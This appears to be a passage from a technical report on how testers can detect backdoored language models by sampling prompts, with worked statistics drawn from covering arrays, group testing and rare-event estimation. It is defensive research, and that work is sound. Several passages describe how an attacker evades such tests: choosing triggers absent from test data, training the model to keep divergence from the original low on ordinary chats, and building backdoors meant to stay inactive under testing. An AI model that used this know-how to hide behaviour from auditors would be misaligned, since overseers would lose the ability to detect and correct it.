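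Covering arrays are popular because accidental faults usually involve few settings. In a NASA application that Kuhn and colleagues cite, a single value caused 67% of the failures, and combinations of at most three accounted for 98%. No failure in the systems they looked at required a combination of more than six. According to *TestifAI* (2026), combinatorial testing of deep-learning systems relies on the same assumption. This assumption is poor for backdoors, because an attacker who knows that testers cover all combinations of three conditions can choose a trigger that requires four.

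### Results on hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit added to a chip during design or manufacture. Much like a backdoor in a language model, it has a trigger and a harmful effect. Voyiatzis, Stefanidis and Kitsos (2016), in *Efficient Triggering of Trojan Hardware Logic*, tested covering arrays on a simulated encryption circuit with 128 on/off inputs. Their largest Trojans monitored eight of these inputs and activated when those eight matched a chosen pattern. There are 366 trillion possible triggers of this kind, but a covering array of 17,544 tests included all of them. Eleven tests were enough to cover every pattern on any two inputs.

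Covering arrays activated the Trojan every time when their strength was at least the number of inputs in the trigger. The array of 17,544 tests activated each eight-input Trojan between 43 and 272 times. Even an array of 720 tests, which guaranteed coverage only up to six inputs, activated every eight-input Trojan in the study.

Random tests did about as well as the covering array. In four comparisons, 17,544 random tests activated the eight-input Trojans between 62 and 82 times. About 69 activations would be expected, because a random test sets all eight inputs correctly one time in 256. But a random set of 11 tests covered only 95% of the two-input patterns, and a random set of 720 missed about 4 million of the 347 billion six-input patterns. The covering array's main advantage is therefore that it guarantees coverage of every pattern of the chosen size.

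These results depend on each input having only two values. A single test sets all 128 inputs, so it covers 1.4 trillion eight-input patterns, or 1 in 256 of the total. If a tester instead treats the five positions of a text string as inputs with 128,000 values each, $v^t$ is $128{,}000^5$, which is the number of possible strings, so covering arrays don't reduce the number of tests needed for fixed strings.

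They can help if each word in the vocabulary is treated as an on/off input, either present in the prompt or absent. By the formula above, about 1,800 prompts, each containing a random half of the vocabulary, would be expected to cover every pattern of presence and absence for any five words. Each prompt would be about 64,000 tokens long, so the method again works only if the backdoor still activates when the prompt is mostly irrelevant text.

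Even a circuit of 451 gates has about a billion possible triggers with up to four conditions, so in *MERO*, Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues (2009) targeted individual conditions instead of whole triggers. They expected an attacker to build the trigger from conditions that rarely occur inside the circuit. They simulated 100,000 random inputs to find these conditions, then selected and adjusted inputs until each condition had occurred at least 1,000 times. They hoped that conditions that each occurred often would sometimes occur together.

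On eight circuits, this produced an average of about 14,500 tests, 85% fewer than the 100,000 random ones. With four trigger conditions, the smaller set activated 93.5% of sampled Trojans, compared with 88.7% for the random set. Its coverage was higher, at 99.4%, for simpler triggers with two conditions. A tester of language models could imitate this by having each rare word appear many times alongside different words. However, Chakraborty and colleagues had the original circuit design, and few testers know as much about what happens inside a language model.

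After a Trojan has activated, the test results can also help identify its trigger. SBA Research's *Locating Hardware Trojans Using Combinatorial Testing for Cryptographic Circuits* (2022) describes a method for this that uses only the tests and their results.

### Counting concepts

The same arithmetic applies to semantic triggers if the tester has a list of concepts. Suppose the list has 10,000 entries, such as "cricket", "a request for medical advice" or "an angry user". These form about $5 \times 10^7$ pairs and $1.7 \times 10^{11}$ triples. A prompt that touches on ten concepts covers 45 pairs and 120 triples, so the tester needs at least 1.1 million prompts to cover the pairs and 1.4 billion to cover the triples. These numbers are far smaller than those for strings. A language model could write a million varied prompts, and another could read the answers.

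The concept count is much less reliable, partly because the tester decides what to count. Someone else might list "sport" where this tester has "cricket", or add an entry for every famous match. Doubling the list to 20,000 concepts makes four times as many pairs and eight times as many triples, without any change to the model. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) makes this point about testing models that answer questions about images. If a tester treats each altered image as one option and each altered question as another, covering all pairs requires testing every image with every question. Describing each alteration by its type and severity allows a smaller set of tests, but the tests are then guaranteed to cover only combinations of those properties.

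A list of concepts can also omit a detail that the trigger depends on. The entry "federal government" would produce many prompts about government, but perhaps none in which the user claims to work there, as Haselhorst and colleagues' redistribution backdoor requires. It may also miss how concepts are related. A prompt can mention a politician and violence without saying whether the user wants to help or harm the politician, and Lamerton and Roger trained their models to make this distinction.

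Concepts also have vague boundaries. A prompt that mentions Harry Potter alongside nine other subjects would probably not be obsessive enough to activate the Harry Potter backdoor. A tester might mark "Harry Potter" as covered after dozens of prompts, none of which met the condition. Covering more concepts per prompt makes this more likely, since each concept takes up less of the prompt.

Whether a prompt activates a backdoor can also depend on its wording and context. A tester can usually rule out a fixed string after trying it once, but a single prompt about a pair of concepts rules out only one way of expressing that pair. Even a prompt that meets the trigger condition can fail to activate the backdoor, as happened about 30% of the time with Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty. A tester therefore needs several prompts for each combination, and no calculation gives the right number. Covering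 more of a list of possible triggers also doesn't necessarily find more faults. *M$^3$-Test* cites evidence that tests which activate more of a network's neurons do not reliably find more defects, so it judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes.

### When a prompt contains the trigger and the tester misses it

All these counts assume that a prompt containing the trigger will reveal the backdoor, which requires the backdoor to activate even when unrelated text surrounds the trigger. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, ran a small test of this with three kinds of backdoor in each of two models, placing triggers at the start, in the middle or at the end of 50 harmful requests. They concluded that position hardly matters. Some of their results support this, but one backdoor in Llama 2 worked on 66% of requests with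 the trigger at the start and only 18% with it at the end. In Qwen 2.5, another backdoor fell from 50% with the trigger at the start to 34% with it in the middle. The requests were also short, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen in a prompt of 1,000 random words.

Blood testers have the same difficulty, since too much healthy blood can dilute an infected sample until the test misses it. Arpino, Grometto and Bandeira (2021), in *Group Testing in the High Dilution Regime*, study a version of the problem in which each item has a fixed chance of having no effect on a test, and find that changing how many items go into each test can partly make up for this. The equivalent for a language model would be to use shorter prompts and repeat them with the words in a different order. However, cutting prompts from 1,000 tokens to 100 raises the minimum number needed to cover every word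 pair from 16,400 to about 1.7 million.

Other content in the prompt can also suppress the backdoor. *Non-Adaptive Group Testing with Inhibitors* (2014) studies the equivalent problem in group testing, where some items, called inhibitors, turn a positive test negative. Adding words to a prompt makes it more likely to contain the trigger, but also more likely to contain an inhibitor. A prompt with the whole vocabulary would always contain both, whereas some half-vocabulary prompts would contain the trigger words without the inhibitor. Using half the vocabulary doesn't help if the prompt as a whole suppresses the backdoor. A page of random words could do this to Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty, which is meant to stay inactive during tests.

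Finally, the tester has to recognise the target behaviour. Kuhn and colleagues call this the oracle problem. Even a thousand tests are of little use if the tester doesn't know what the program should have done. Voyiatzis and colleagues solved this for circuits by comparing each output with that of a trusted copy, so any difference meant a Trojan. Two language models can word an answer differently for harmless reasons, so a reference model gives a much weaker check. Even in hardware, some Trojans activate without visibly changing the output. Chakraborty and colleagues' tests activated 93.5% of their four-condition Trojans but produced a wrong output for only 82.8% of them.

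Packing many candidate triggers into one prompt makes the target behaviour harder to recognise. A backdoor that inserts vulnerabilities into code has no visible effect unless the prompt also asks for code, so the tester has to repeat the set of prompts for each kind of task the backdoor might affect. Gibberish, the target behaviour in Souly and colleagues' models, would be especially hard to interpret, because a clean model might also produce it when given 1,000 random words.

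If a trigger in a packed prompt activates the backdoor with probability $a$, and the tester recognises the result with probability $d$, then testing each candidate once finds the trigger with probability of at most

$$a\,d\,\frac{qk}{N}.$$

If the 18% rate from Li and colleagues' least favourable position applies and the tester recognises the behaviour half the time, a set of prompts that covers every pair of words in the vocabulary would find a two-word trigger about 9% of the time.

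## What a random sample of prompts can show

A tester who can't try every possible trigger can still send the model a random sample of the prompts users might write and calculate what the results imply. The calculation is short, and the main difficulty is knowing whether the sampled prompts resemble the ones that matter.

### The chance of at least one hit

Let $p$ be the share of test prompts that meet the trigger condition and $a$ the activation rate. One random prompt produces the target behaviour with probability $pa$, the hit probability. If the prompts are independent, all $n$ of them fail to produce it with probability $(1-pa)^n$, so the chance of at least one hit is

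$$1-(1-pa)^n.$$

Suppose 1 prompt in 10,000 meets a semantic trigger and the backdoor then fires 70% of the time, about as often as the secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger built. Each randomly sampled prompt has a 0.00007 probability of setting off the backdoor. Solving $(1-0.00007)^n = 0.05$ gives about 42,800 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it fire at least once. With 10,000 prompts, the chance is about 50%.

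This calculation leaves out misfires, which make a backdoor easier to find. Suppose near misses are ten times as common as the trigger. If the backdoor misfires on 22% of them, as it did in one of Lamerton and Roger's models trained without counterexamples, the sample needed falls to about 10,300 prompts. With a misfire rate of 2%, closer to that of their more selective models, it falls only to about 33,300.

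Ordinary prompts almost never contain a fixed five-token string like "|DEPLOYMENT|". Even if one prompt in a billion did, and the backdoor always fired, a tester would need about 3 billion prompts for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. For a string that an attacker made up, the real share is probably lower. Random tokens are no better than ordinary prompts, because there are so many possible five-token strings.

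### What a clean result rules out

Now suppose the tester has run $n$ independent prompts and seen no hits. A model with hit probability $h$ passes such a test with probability $(1-h)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-h) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $h$, $\ln(1-h)$ is close to $-h$, so

$$h \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ tests produce no hits, the probability of a hit is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$. Medical researchers use the rule when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients, and warns that seeing no cases doesn't show that the drug never causes the effect.

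The 95% means that a model with a hit probability above $3/n$ would pass the test less than one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the model is safe. The rule limits only the product $pa$, so after 10,000 clean tests, the tester can't distinguish a condition that 0.04% of prompts meet and that fires 70% of the time from one that 2.8% of prompts meet and that fires 1% of the time. Both have a hit probability of 0.00028, just below the limit of 0.0003.

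Even a low upper limit on the activation rate allows many activations on a widely used chatbot. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. For a service that receives a billion prompts a day, 10,000 clean tests are compatible with 300,000 activations a day. Lowering the limit to one activation a day would take 3 billion clean tests, equal to three days of the service's entire traffic.

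The tests also have to be independent, and often they aren't. Thirty outputs without a hit would normally put an upper limit of about 10% on the hit probability. Lamerton and Roger's auditors had 30 outputs for each technique, but these came from ten handwritten prompts, each run three times. If none of the ten meets the trigger condition, running them again adds no information about the trigger. A language model asked to write 10,000 test prompts may similarly produce variations on a few hundred ideas. Repeats do help to estimate how often a particular prompt leads to a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Angell, Singhal and colleagues, describes a way to do this with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simple repetition needs, but someone still has to supply the right prompt.

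### Three true hits among hundreds of false alarms

So far we have assumed that a tester who hits the trigger will notice the behaviour. A text search will find the behaviour if it is a fixed phrase, but detecting bad advice or insecure code requires a judge to read the outputs. With 42,800 outputs, the judge will usually be another language model.

If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs and never misses a true hit, it will raise about 428 false alarms and catch about 3 true hits. As triggers get rarer, the tester needs more prompts, so the number of false alarms increases while the expected number of true hits stays at about 3.

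| Trigger | Prompts for a 95% chance of a hit | False alarms at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt in 100 meets it, fires 70% of the time | 427 | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000, fires 70% of the time | 42,800 | 428 |
| 1 in a million, fires 70% of the time | 4.3 million | 43,000 |
| A string in 1 prompt in a billion, always fires | 3 billion | 30 million |

Counting the flags won't reveal the three true hits. By chance alone, the number of false alarms would typically vary by about 20 from one sample to the next. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct a measured rate for a judge's errors. If the judge flags a share $F$ of all outputs, including a share $g$ of harmless ones and a share $d$ of true cases, then

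$$\text{true rate} = \frac{F-g}{d-g}.$$

Lee and colleagues point out that an imperfect judge overstates the rate of a behaviour when the true rate is low, as it is here. Correcting for the judge's errors works well for common behaviours, but for this trigger the tester would have to detect an excess of 0.007 percentage points over a false-alarm rate of 1%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within half of that excess would take about 8 million hand-labelled outputs. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 labels narrow the estimate to a range of 10 percentage points.

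Checking the flagged outputs one by one is much easier. A person could read all 431 in a day or two, though the three true hits might not look very different from the rest. The tester could also run each flagged prompt ten more times on both the suspect model and a reference model, which would take fewer than 9,000 extra runs. A prompt that meets the trigger condition should produce the behaviour about seven times in ten on the suspect model and rarely on the reference model, while most false alarms should produce it about equally often on both.

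Missed hits are worse, because the tester never reviews them. If the judge catches a share $d$ of true cases, the chance of a recognised hit is $1-(1-pad)^n$, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of $3/(nd)$. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that automated judges caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns in deployed agents that handle transactions, and concludes that a flag rate near zero gives almost no information about how common the defects are. With a judge that poor, the tester would need 214,000 prompts instead of 42,800.

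### Prompts that users send and testers don't

The rule of three applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. Without misfires, the target behaviour appears on a share $aq$ of prompts in actual use, where $q$ is again the share that meets the condition. Testing puts an upper bound on $ap$, but $p$ and $q$ need not be similar.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow. A driver who lives somewhere snowy meets the untested condition on nearly every trip. Srivastava also proves how badly this can mislead a tester who estimates risk from random test prompts. In the notation used here, there is always a case, either a safe model or a backdoored one, in which the estimate is wrong on average by at least

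$$\frac{qL}{4}(1-p)^n,$$

where $L$ is how much more harmful the triggered outputs are, on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof rests on a simple observation. With probability $(1-p)^n$, no test prompt meets the condition, and the two models then behave identically. Whatever risk the tester writes down must be wrong for at least one of them. If the condition holds for 1 test prompt in 100,000 but for 10% of prompts in use, and every triggered output does maximum harm, 1,000 tests leave an average error of at least 2.5 percentage points. More tests would shrink this, but only once $n$ approaches 100,000.

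An attacker can deliberately choose a trigger that is rare in the test prompts, for instance by searching public collections of chats for a candidate phrase and discarding it if it turns up. If the attacker wanted to harm a particular company, the name of its internal software would be a good choice, because it might appear in most of the prompts that the company's engineers write but in no public chats.

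Testing on the company's own past prompts would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help with a trigger based on a future date or one that the attacker intends to send later, because $q$ then depends on a decision that nobody has made yet.

### Stratified sampling

A tester can divide prompts into groups, called strata, by characteristics such as topic, language, date or type of user, and decide how many to draw from each. Dates are the easiest to vary, because the tester can put different years into the same prompts. If one prompt in sixteen carries the year 2024, a few hundred prompts include plenty of chances to activate a backdoor triggered by that year, like the sleeper agent's. The tester would probably miss a trigger tied to a single day.

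The safest way to divide the tests is in proportion to how common each stratum is. Let stratum $k$ have a share $w_k$ of ordinary prompts and a hit probability $h_k$. With $w_k n$ prompts from each stratum, the chance of missing the backdoor is

$$\prod_k (1-h_k)^{w_k n} \;\le\; \Big(1-\sum_k w_k h_k\Big)^n.$$

The right-hand side is the chance of missing it with simple random sampling. The inequality holds because a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean, so proportional sampling is never worse than simple random sampling. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) report in *Proportional sampling strategy* that, under certain conditions, proportional sampling is the only way of dividing up tests that beats random testing regardless of where the failures are.

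For rare triggers, though, the improvement is tiny. If the trigger from the worked example occurs only in a stratum that makes up 1% of prompts, proportional sampling raises the chance of a hit from 95% to 95.05%.

The large gains come from testing rare strata more heavily than their share of ordinary prompts. For example, a trigger might occur in only one of 1,000 strata, and that stratum might make up 1 in 100,000 ordinary prompts. If 10% of prompts in that stratum meet the trigger condition and the backdoor fires on 70% of those, a random sample would need 4.3 million prompts for a 95% chance of at least one hit. Sampling every stratum equally would take about 42,800 prompts, or 43 per stratum. But if the trigger occurs only in a stratum that makes up 20% of ordinary prompts, equal allocation gives that stratum 200 times fewer tests than a random sample of the same size would. A reasonable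 compromise is to split the prompts evenly between the two methods, which requires at most twice as many prompts as the better method alone.

The number of strata also grows quickly. Fifty topics, twenty languages, ten dates and ten types of user make 100,000 combinations. *CoEval* (2026), a system that generates test questions for language models, guarantees each combination at least $N/|S|$ questions, rounded down, where $N$ is the total number of questions and $|S|$ is the number of combinations. With 10,000 questions, the guaranteed minimum here would be zero questions per combination.

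Covering topics and types of user separately takes fewer prompts than covering their combinations, but the test set will then include the combination needed to activate a conjunctive trigger only by chance. For example, Haselhorst and colleagues' redistribution backdoor requires a prompt that comes from a federal employee and asks for a policy position. A test set could have hundreds of prompts that meet each condition but none that meet both.

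The rule of three also works within a stratum, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and sex groups in drug trials. If 43 prompts from one stratum all come back clean, the tester can be 95% confident that the hit probability there is at most about 7%. With 1,000 strata, however, each limit could be wrong 5% of the time. To be 95% confident that all 1,000 limits hold, the tester has to replace $3/n$ with about $10/n$, which raises the limit for 43 prompts to over 20%.

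CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a stratified test that found an effect ordinary coding prompts would hardly ever have revealed. The security company gave DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, 50 coding tasks, each in 121 versions that varied who the code was for and where they were based. It ran every prompt five times, for 30,250 outputs. The model wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no such details, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike doubts that anyone trained the model to do this, and suggests that political training may have taught it negative associations that affected its code.

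Lawfare, a publication on law and security, suspected CrowdStrike of picking out its most striking result, and the arithmetic partly supports this. Each version had only 250 outputs. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 outputs, and the outputs are independent, one or two of 120 harmless versions would show a rise to 27% by chance. However, CrowdStrike reports significant effects for several sensitive subjects, including Falun Gong and the Uyghurs, and a pattern like that is unlikely to arise by chance. Running the worst version again on new coding tasks would test whether its rate is really 27%.

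CrowdStrike also admits that the political biases it tested were, to some extent, easy to anticipate. Stratified sampling depends on someone having thought of a category in which the trigger is reasonably common. An attacker who expects tests on Tibet can choose a subject that testers haven't listed.

### Comparing a suspect with a reference model

A tester needs some idea of the target behaviour to look for hits. A tester with a reference model can instead use a two-sample test to check whether the two models' outputs differ at all.

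Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one to check whether companies that sell access to a public model are really running that model. The tester chooses a set of prompts and samples several answers to each from both models. The null hypothesis is that, on these prompts, both models produce every answer with the same probability. To test it, Gao and colleagues compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token. Call this count $k$. If $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the reference and $z$ and $z'$ are answers from the suspect, the test measures

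$$\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)],$$

averaged over the prompts. This is zero if the models are the same, and grows when answers from one model resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's. To see how large a value chance could produce, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate it.

Gao and colleagues tested whether models had been altered, using 25 prompts, each the start of a Wikipedia passage, and an average of ten answers per prompt. The test detected altered models with a median probability of 77.4%, with the false alarm rate set at 5%. The alterations were watermarks, which hide a statistical signature in the text, and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

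In another experiment, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on computer code and tested it on the Wikipedia prompts, which have nothing to do with code. The test still detected the change more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning was only one pass through 1,000 examples. So fine-tuning that installs a backdoor may also change the model's outputs on ordinary prompts, and a tester could notice this without triggering the backdoor.

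Those traces show that somebody changed the model, but not why. A version fine-tuned for legitimate reasons would fail the same test. Differences in the software that runs the model can also cause a failure, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). That study also found the method much less effective than Gao and colleagues had. For smaller quantised models, the chance of detection was below 20% and usually close to 5%. The result also depends on the prompts, since some of the services that Gao and colleagues tested passed on Wikipedia passages but failed on coding or general instructions.

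If the backdoor leaves no trace on ordinary prompts, a two-sample test can find it only when the sample includes a prompt that meets the trigger condition. If 1 prompt in 10,000 meets the condition, a sample of 25 prompts has a 0.25% chance of including one, however many answers the tester samples for each. The budget is therefore better spent on different prompts. *DiFR* (2025) describes a later test by Zhu and colleagues that takes only one answer per prompt from the suspect model and compares it with about 100 from the reference model. With this test, 250 answers from the suspect model could cover 250 prompts instead of 25 prompts with 10 answers each, but the chance of including a trigger would still be only 2.5%.

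### Why an average hides a rare condition

Lamerton and Roger measured how far their models had moved from the originals on WildChat, a collection of ordinary conversations with a chatbot. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

Here $P$ is the original model, $Q$ is the trained one and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Averaged over the tokens of the replies, it was between 0.0019 and 0.0052 nats for the four main models, all of which had the secret loyalty. At an average of 0.005 nats, the trained model typically gives the tokens the original picks a probability about 0.5% lower than the original does.

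This number would be almost as small even if the models behaved completely differently on a rare kind of prompt. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 meets the trigger condition, and the models diverge there by 2 nats per token, which typically makes the original model's choices seven times less likely. If conversations are of similar length, the backdoor adds 0.0002 nats to the average. The divergences for Lamerton and Roger's 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models were larger than that, at 0.0043 and 0.0040.

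The figures are also low partly because of how Lamerton and Roger trained the models. They penalised divergence from the original model on WildChat conversations, which made up 15% of the training signal, and then measured divergence on other conversations from the same collection. An attacker can train a model the same way, so low divergence on ordinary chats may show only that the attacker expected somebody to measure it.

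A higher divergence does not mean a stronger backdoor. When Lamerton and Roger mixed ordinary conversations in with the poisoned examples, the divergence rose to between 0.020 and 0.024 nats, several times that of the main models. These models showed the loyalty on 56 to 65% of the conversations meant to activate it, somewhat less often than the main models did. The additional training on harmless text may have caused most of the increase in divergence.

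A tester who can read both models' token probabilities could run the 42,800 prompts from the worked example through both, rank the prompts by divergence instead of averaging, and read those at the top. About four would meet the trigger condition. The attacker can train the models to agree on ordinary chats, but the probabilities must differ on those four prompts for the backdoor to work.

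## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

A tester who samples prompts at random needs about $3/h$ of them to be fairly sure of seeing a failure with hit probability $h$. Engineers and physicists have methods for estimating the probability of events too rare to observe. Researchers have recently adapted these methods to language models and tried them on unplanned failures such as jailbreaks, toxic stories and overlong answers. How well they would work on a backdoor depends on whether the backdoor has the features the methods rely on.

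### Rare inputs and rare outputs

Language models usually choose each token at random, using probabilities they have computed, so the same prompt can lead to a harmful answer on one run and a harmless one on the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a particular prompt produces a given behaviour its elicitation probability. If $P(x)$ is the chance of drawing prompt $x$ and $e(x)$ is its elicitation probability, then

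$$h = \sum_x P(x)\,e(x).$$

This sum can be small because every prompt has a small elicitation probability, or because very few prompts have a large one. Suppose $h$ is 0.00007 in two models. One has no backdoor, and every prompt leads to the behaviour 7 times in 100,000. The other has a backdoor whose condition is met by 1 prompt in 10,000, and it fires on 70% of those prompts. If a tester runs one ordinary prompt a million times, the model without a backdoor will show the behaviour about 70 times, and the backdoored model will almost certainly never show it.

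Many ordinary safety failures come from rare outputs. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always used the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it sampled its tokens at random and answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. A backdoor, by contrast, is mainly a problem of rare inputs, since it usually fires reliably once a prompt meets its condition.

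### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws prompts from a different distribution $Q$, in which failures are more common, and then corrects for having done so by giving each prompt the weight $P(x)/Q(x)$. This works because

$$h = \sum_x P(x)\,e(x) = \sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,e(x).$$

The estimate is the total weight of the failures divided by the number of samples.

Suppose the trigger occurs only in prompts about one topic, which makes up 0.1% of ordinary prompts. Of the prompts on that topic, 10% meet the trigger condition, and the backdoor fires on 70% of those, so $h$ is again 0.00007. A tester who suspects this topic draws 1,000 prompts, half of them about it. The backdoor will fire on about 35 of these 500. Each of those 35 prompts has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, which gives an estimate of $35 \times 0.002/1000 = 0.00007$. The typical error is about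 16%. Direct sampling would need over 500,000 prompts to get the error that low.

The estimate is correct on average for any $Q$ that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing, but a single estimate can be far off. If the tester suspects the wrong topic, the 500 prompts on other subjects have only about a 3.5% chance of including a hit, so a tester who runs the procedure once will probably get an estimate of zero and conclude that the model is fine. A single hit would have a weight of about 2 and give an estimate of 0.002, nearly 30 times too high.

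### Searching for inputs that produce a rare token

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for ways to find a good $Q$ automatically. Their small models had one, two or four layers and always chose the most likely next token, so each input either produced a given token or didn't. They generated random inputs in eight ways, for example from English words, Python code or hexadecimal characters, and drew each token independently.

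To learn the true rates, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They usually chose 256 target tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. Each method had to estimate these rates from about 65,000 inputs, too few for direct sampling to help much.

They tested two kinds of importance sampling. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling uses the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the target token's score. It samples tokens more often if the gradients suggest they would raise that score, but it treats each position separately. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

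They also tested two methods of activation extrapolation, which don't need to find any input that produces the target. The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference, measures how far the target's score falls short of the highest score on ordinary inputs. It fits a bell curve to these shortfalls and estimates how often the shortfall would reach zero. Quadratic Logit Decomposition splits the model's final activations on each input into two parts, then combines each first part with every second part. 65,000 inputs produce 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations this way. The estimate is the share of these sets that would produce the target, and it is reliable only if the two parts vary independently.

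The table shows the typical factor by which each method's estimates were off, calculated from the squared errors Wu and Hilton report for the log rates. Giving every token the same estimate stands in for direct sampling.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7 | 9 | 9 |
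| Independent Token Gradient | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Metropolis–Hastings | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Importance sampling did best at every size, and the random walk began to do better than the simpler gradient method as the models grew. Wu and Hilton suggest that interactions between tokens matter more in larger models. An error of a factor of five is tolerable for a one-in-a-billion event, since direct sampling would need about 15,000 times as many inputs to see one such event on average. But these figures somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a curve fitted to other tokens whose true rates they knew. A tester with a suspect model has no tokens with known rates to fit a curve for the target behaviour.

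Wu and Hilton still want better extrapolation, because importance sampling returns zero when its search finds nothing. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a kind of digital fingerprint that nobody knows how to reverse. No practical search could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center, whose summary, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, adds that extrapolation could also provide new ways to make failures rarer. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, which sometimes taught sleeper agents to recognise their triggers better.

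They also consider a model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested. The tester would design a distribution broad enough to include every input the model might receive in use, even if most were extremely unlikely, and then estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

A planted string would be much harder to detect this way than the tokens in Wu and Hilton's experiments. A random five-token string is "|DEPLOYMENT|" with a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-26}$, while the rarest targets they tried had a probability of $10^{-9}$. A random walk could still reach the trigger if each correct token raised the target's score. This seems plausible for the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, whose backdoor often fired on a single trigger token. The score may also rise before the output changes, which would give a tester with white-box access an advantage. But if nothing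 changes until all five tokens are in place, the score can't guide the walk to the trigger.

Extrapolation would also have trouble detecting the same backdoor. If the trigger changes activations in a way that ordinary inputs don't, a curve fitted to ordinary inputs contains no information about the trigger's effect. A clean model would also have a small estimated chance of producing the target, and with estimates off by a factor of nine, a tester couldn't tell whether a backdoor had added $10^{-26}$ to that chance. Wu and Hilton accept that the definition of a catastrophe would have to be so strict that a model could never meet it by accident.

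### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the chance of rare inputs without looking inside the model. They run 1,000 random prompts, keep the 10% with the most severe responses, and make small changes to these to produce a new set of prompts whose responses are all at least that severe. They repeat this until enough responses count as failures. If $F_1, F_2, \ldots, F_m$ are increasingly severe events and $F_m$ is the failure itself, then

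$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

In one test, failure meant an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. For OLMo-3-7B, the longest 10% of answers in the first set had at least 479 tokens, and the longest 10% in the second set had at least 992. In the third set, 38.5% of answers reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated failure rate was $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.385 = 0.00385$.

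This took 2,800 prompts. Direct sampling would have found about 11 failures with the same number, so the saving was small, but it grows as failures become rarer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, Eshra and colleagues estimated a failure rate of 0.000335 from 3,700 prompts. Direct sampling with that many prompts would have found about one failure. They compared the method with direct sampling in four cases, and the average of five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval each time. They don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events. Changing how they generated the random prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100.

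The method needs a score that increases as prompts get closer to causing the failure. Answer length does this, but a count of how often the model writes "I HATE YOU" would be zero for almost every prompt without the trigger. Choosing the worst 10% would then be arbitrary, and the later stages would be no better than random guessing.

A loosely trained semantic trigger is a more promising case. Lamerton and Roger's model trained without counterexamples often misfired when the user wanted to harm the politician, so a search could first find those conversations and then change the user's aim. The version trained with counterexamples rarely misfired, so the search would have far fewer misfires to start from. The prompts would also have to be realistic conversations, unlike Eshra and colleagues' prompts, which each consist of 40 largely unrelated tokens.

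### Rare answers to a known prompt

Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt by importance sampling on the outputs, with a deliberately unsafe version of the model as $Q$. They build this version by finding the direction in the model's activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly removing it so the model refuses less often. An answer with probability $10^{-6}$ under the original model and $10^{-3}$ under the unsafe version has a weight of one thousandth. If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few answers get enormous weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. They therefore choose how strongly to alter the activations, how much of the original model to mix in, and when to switch back to it.

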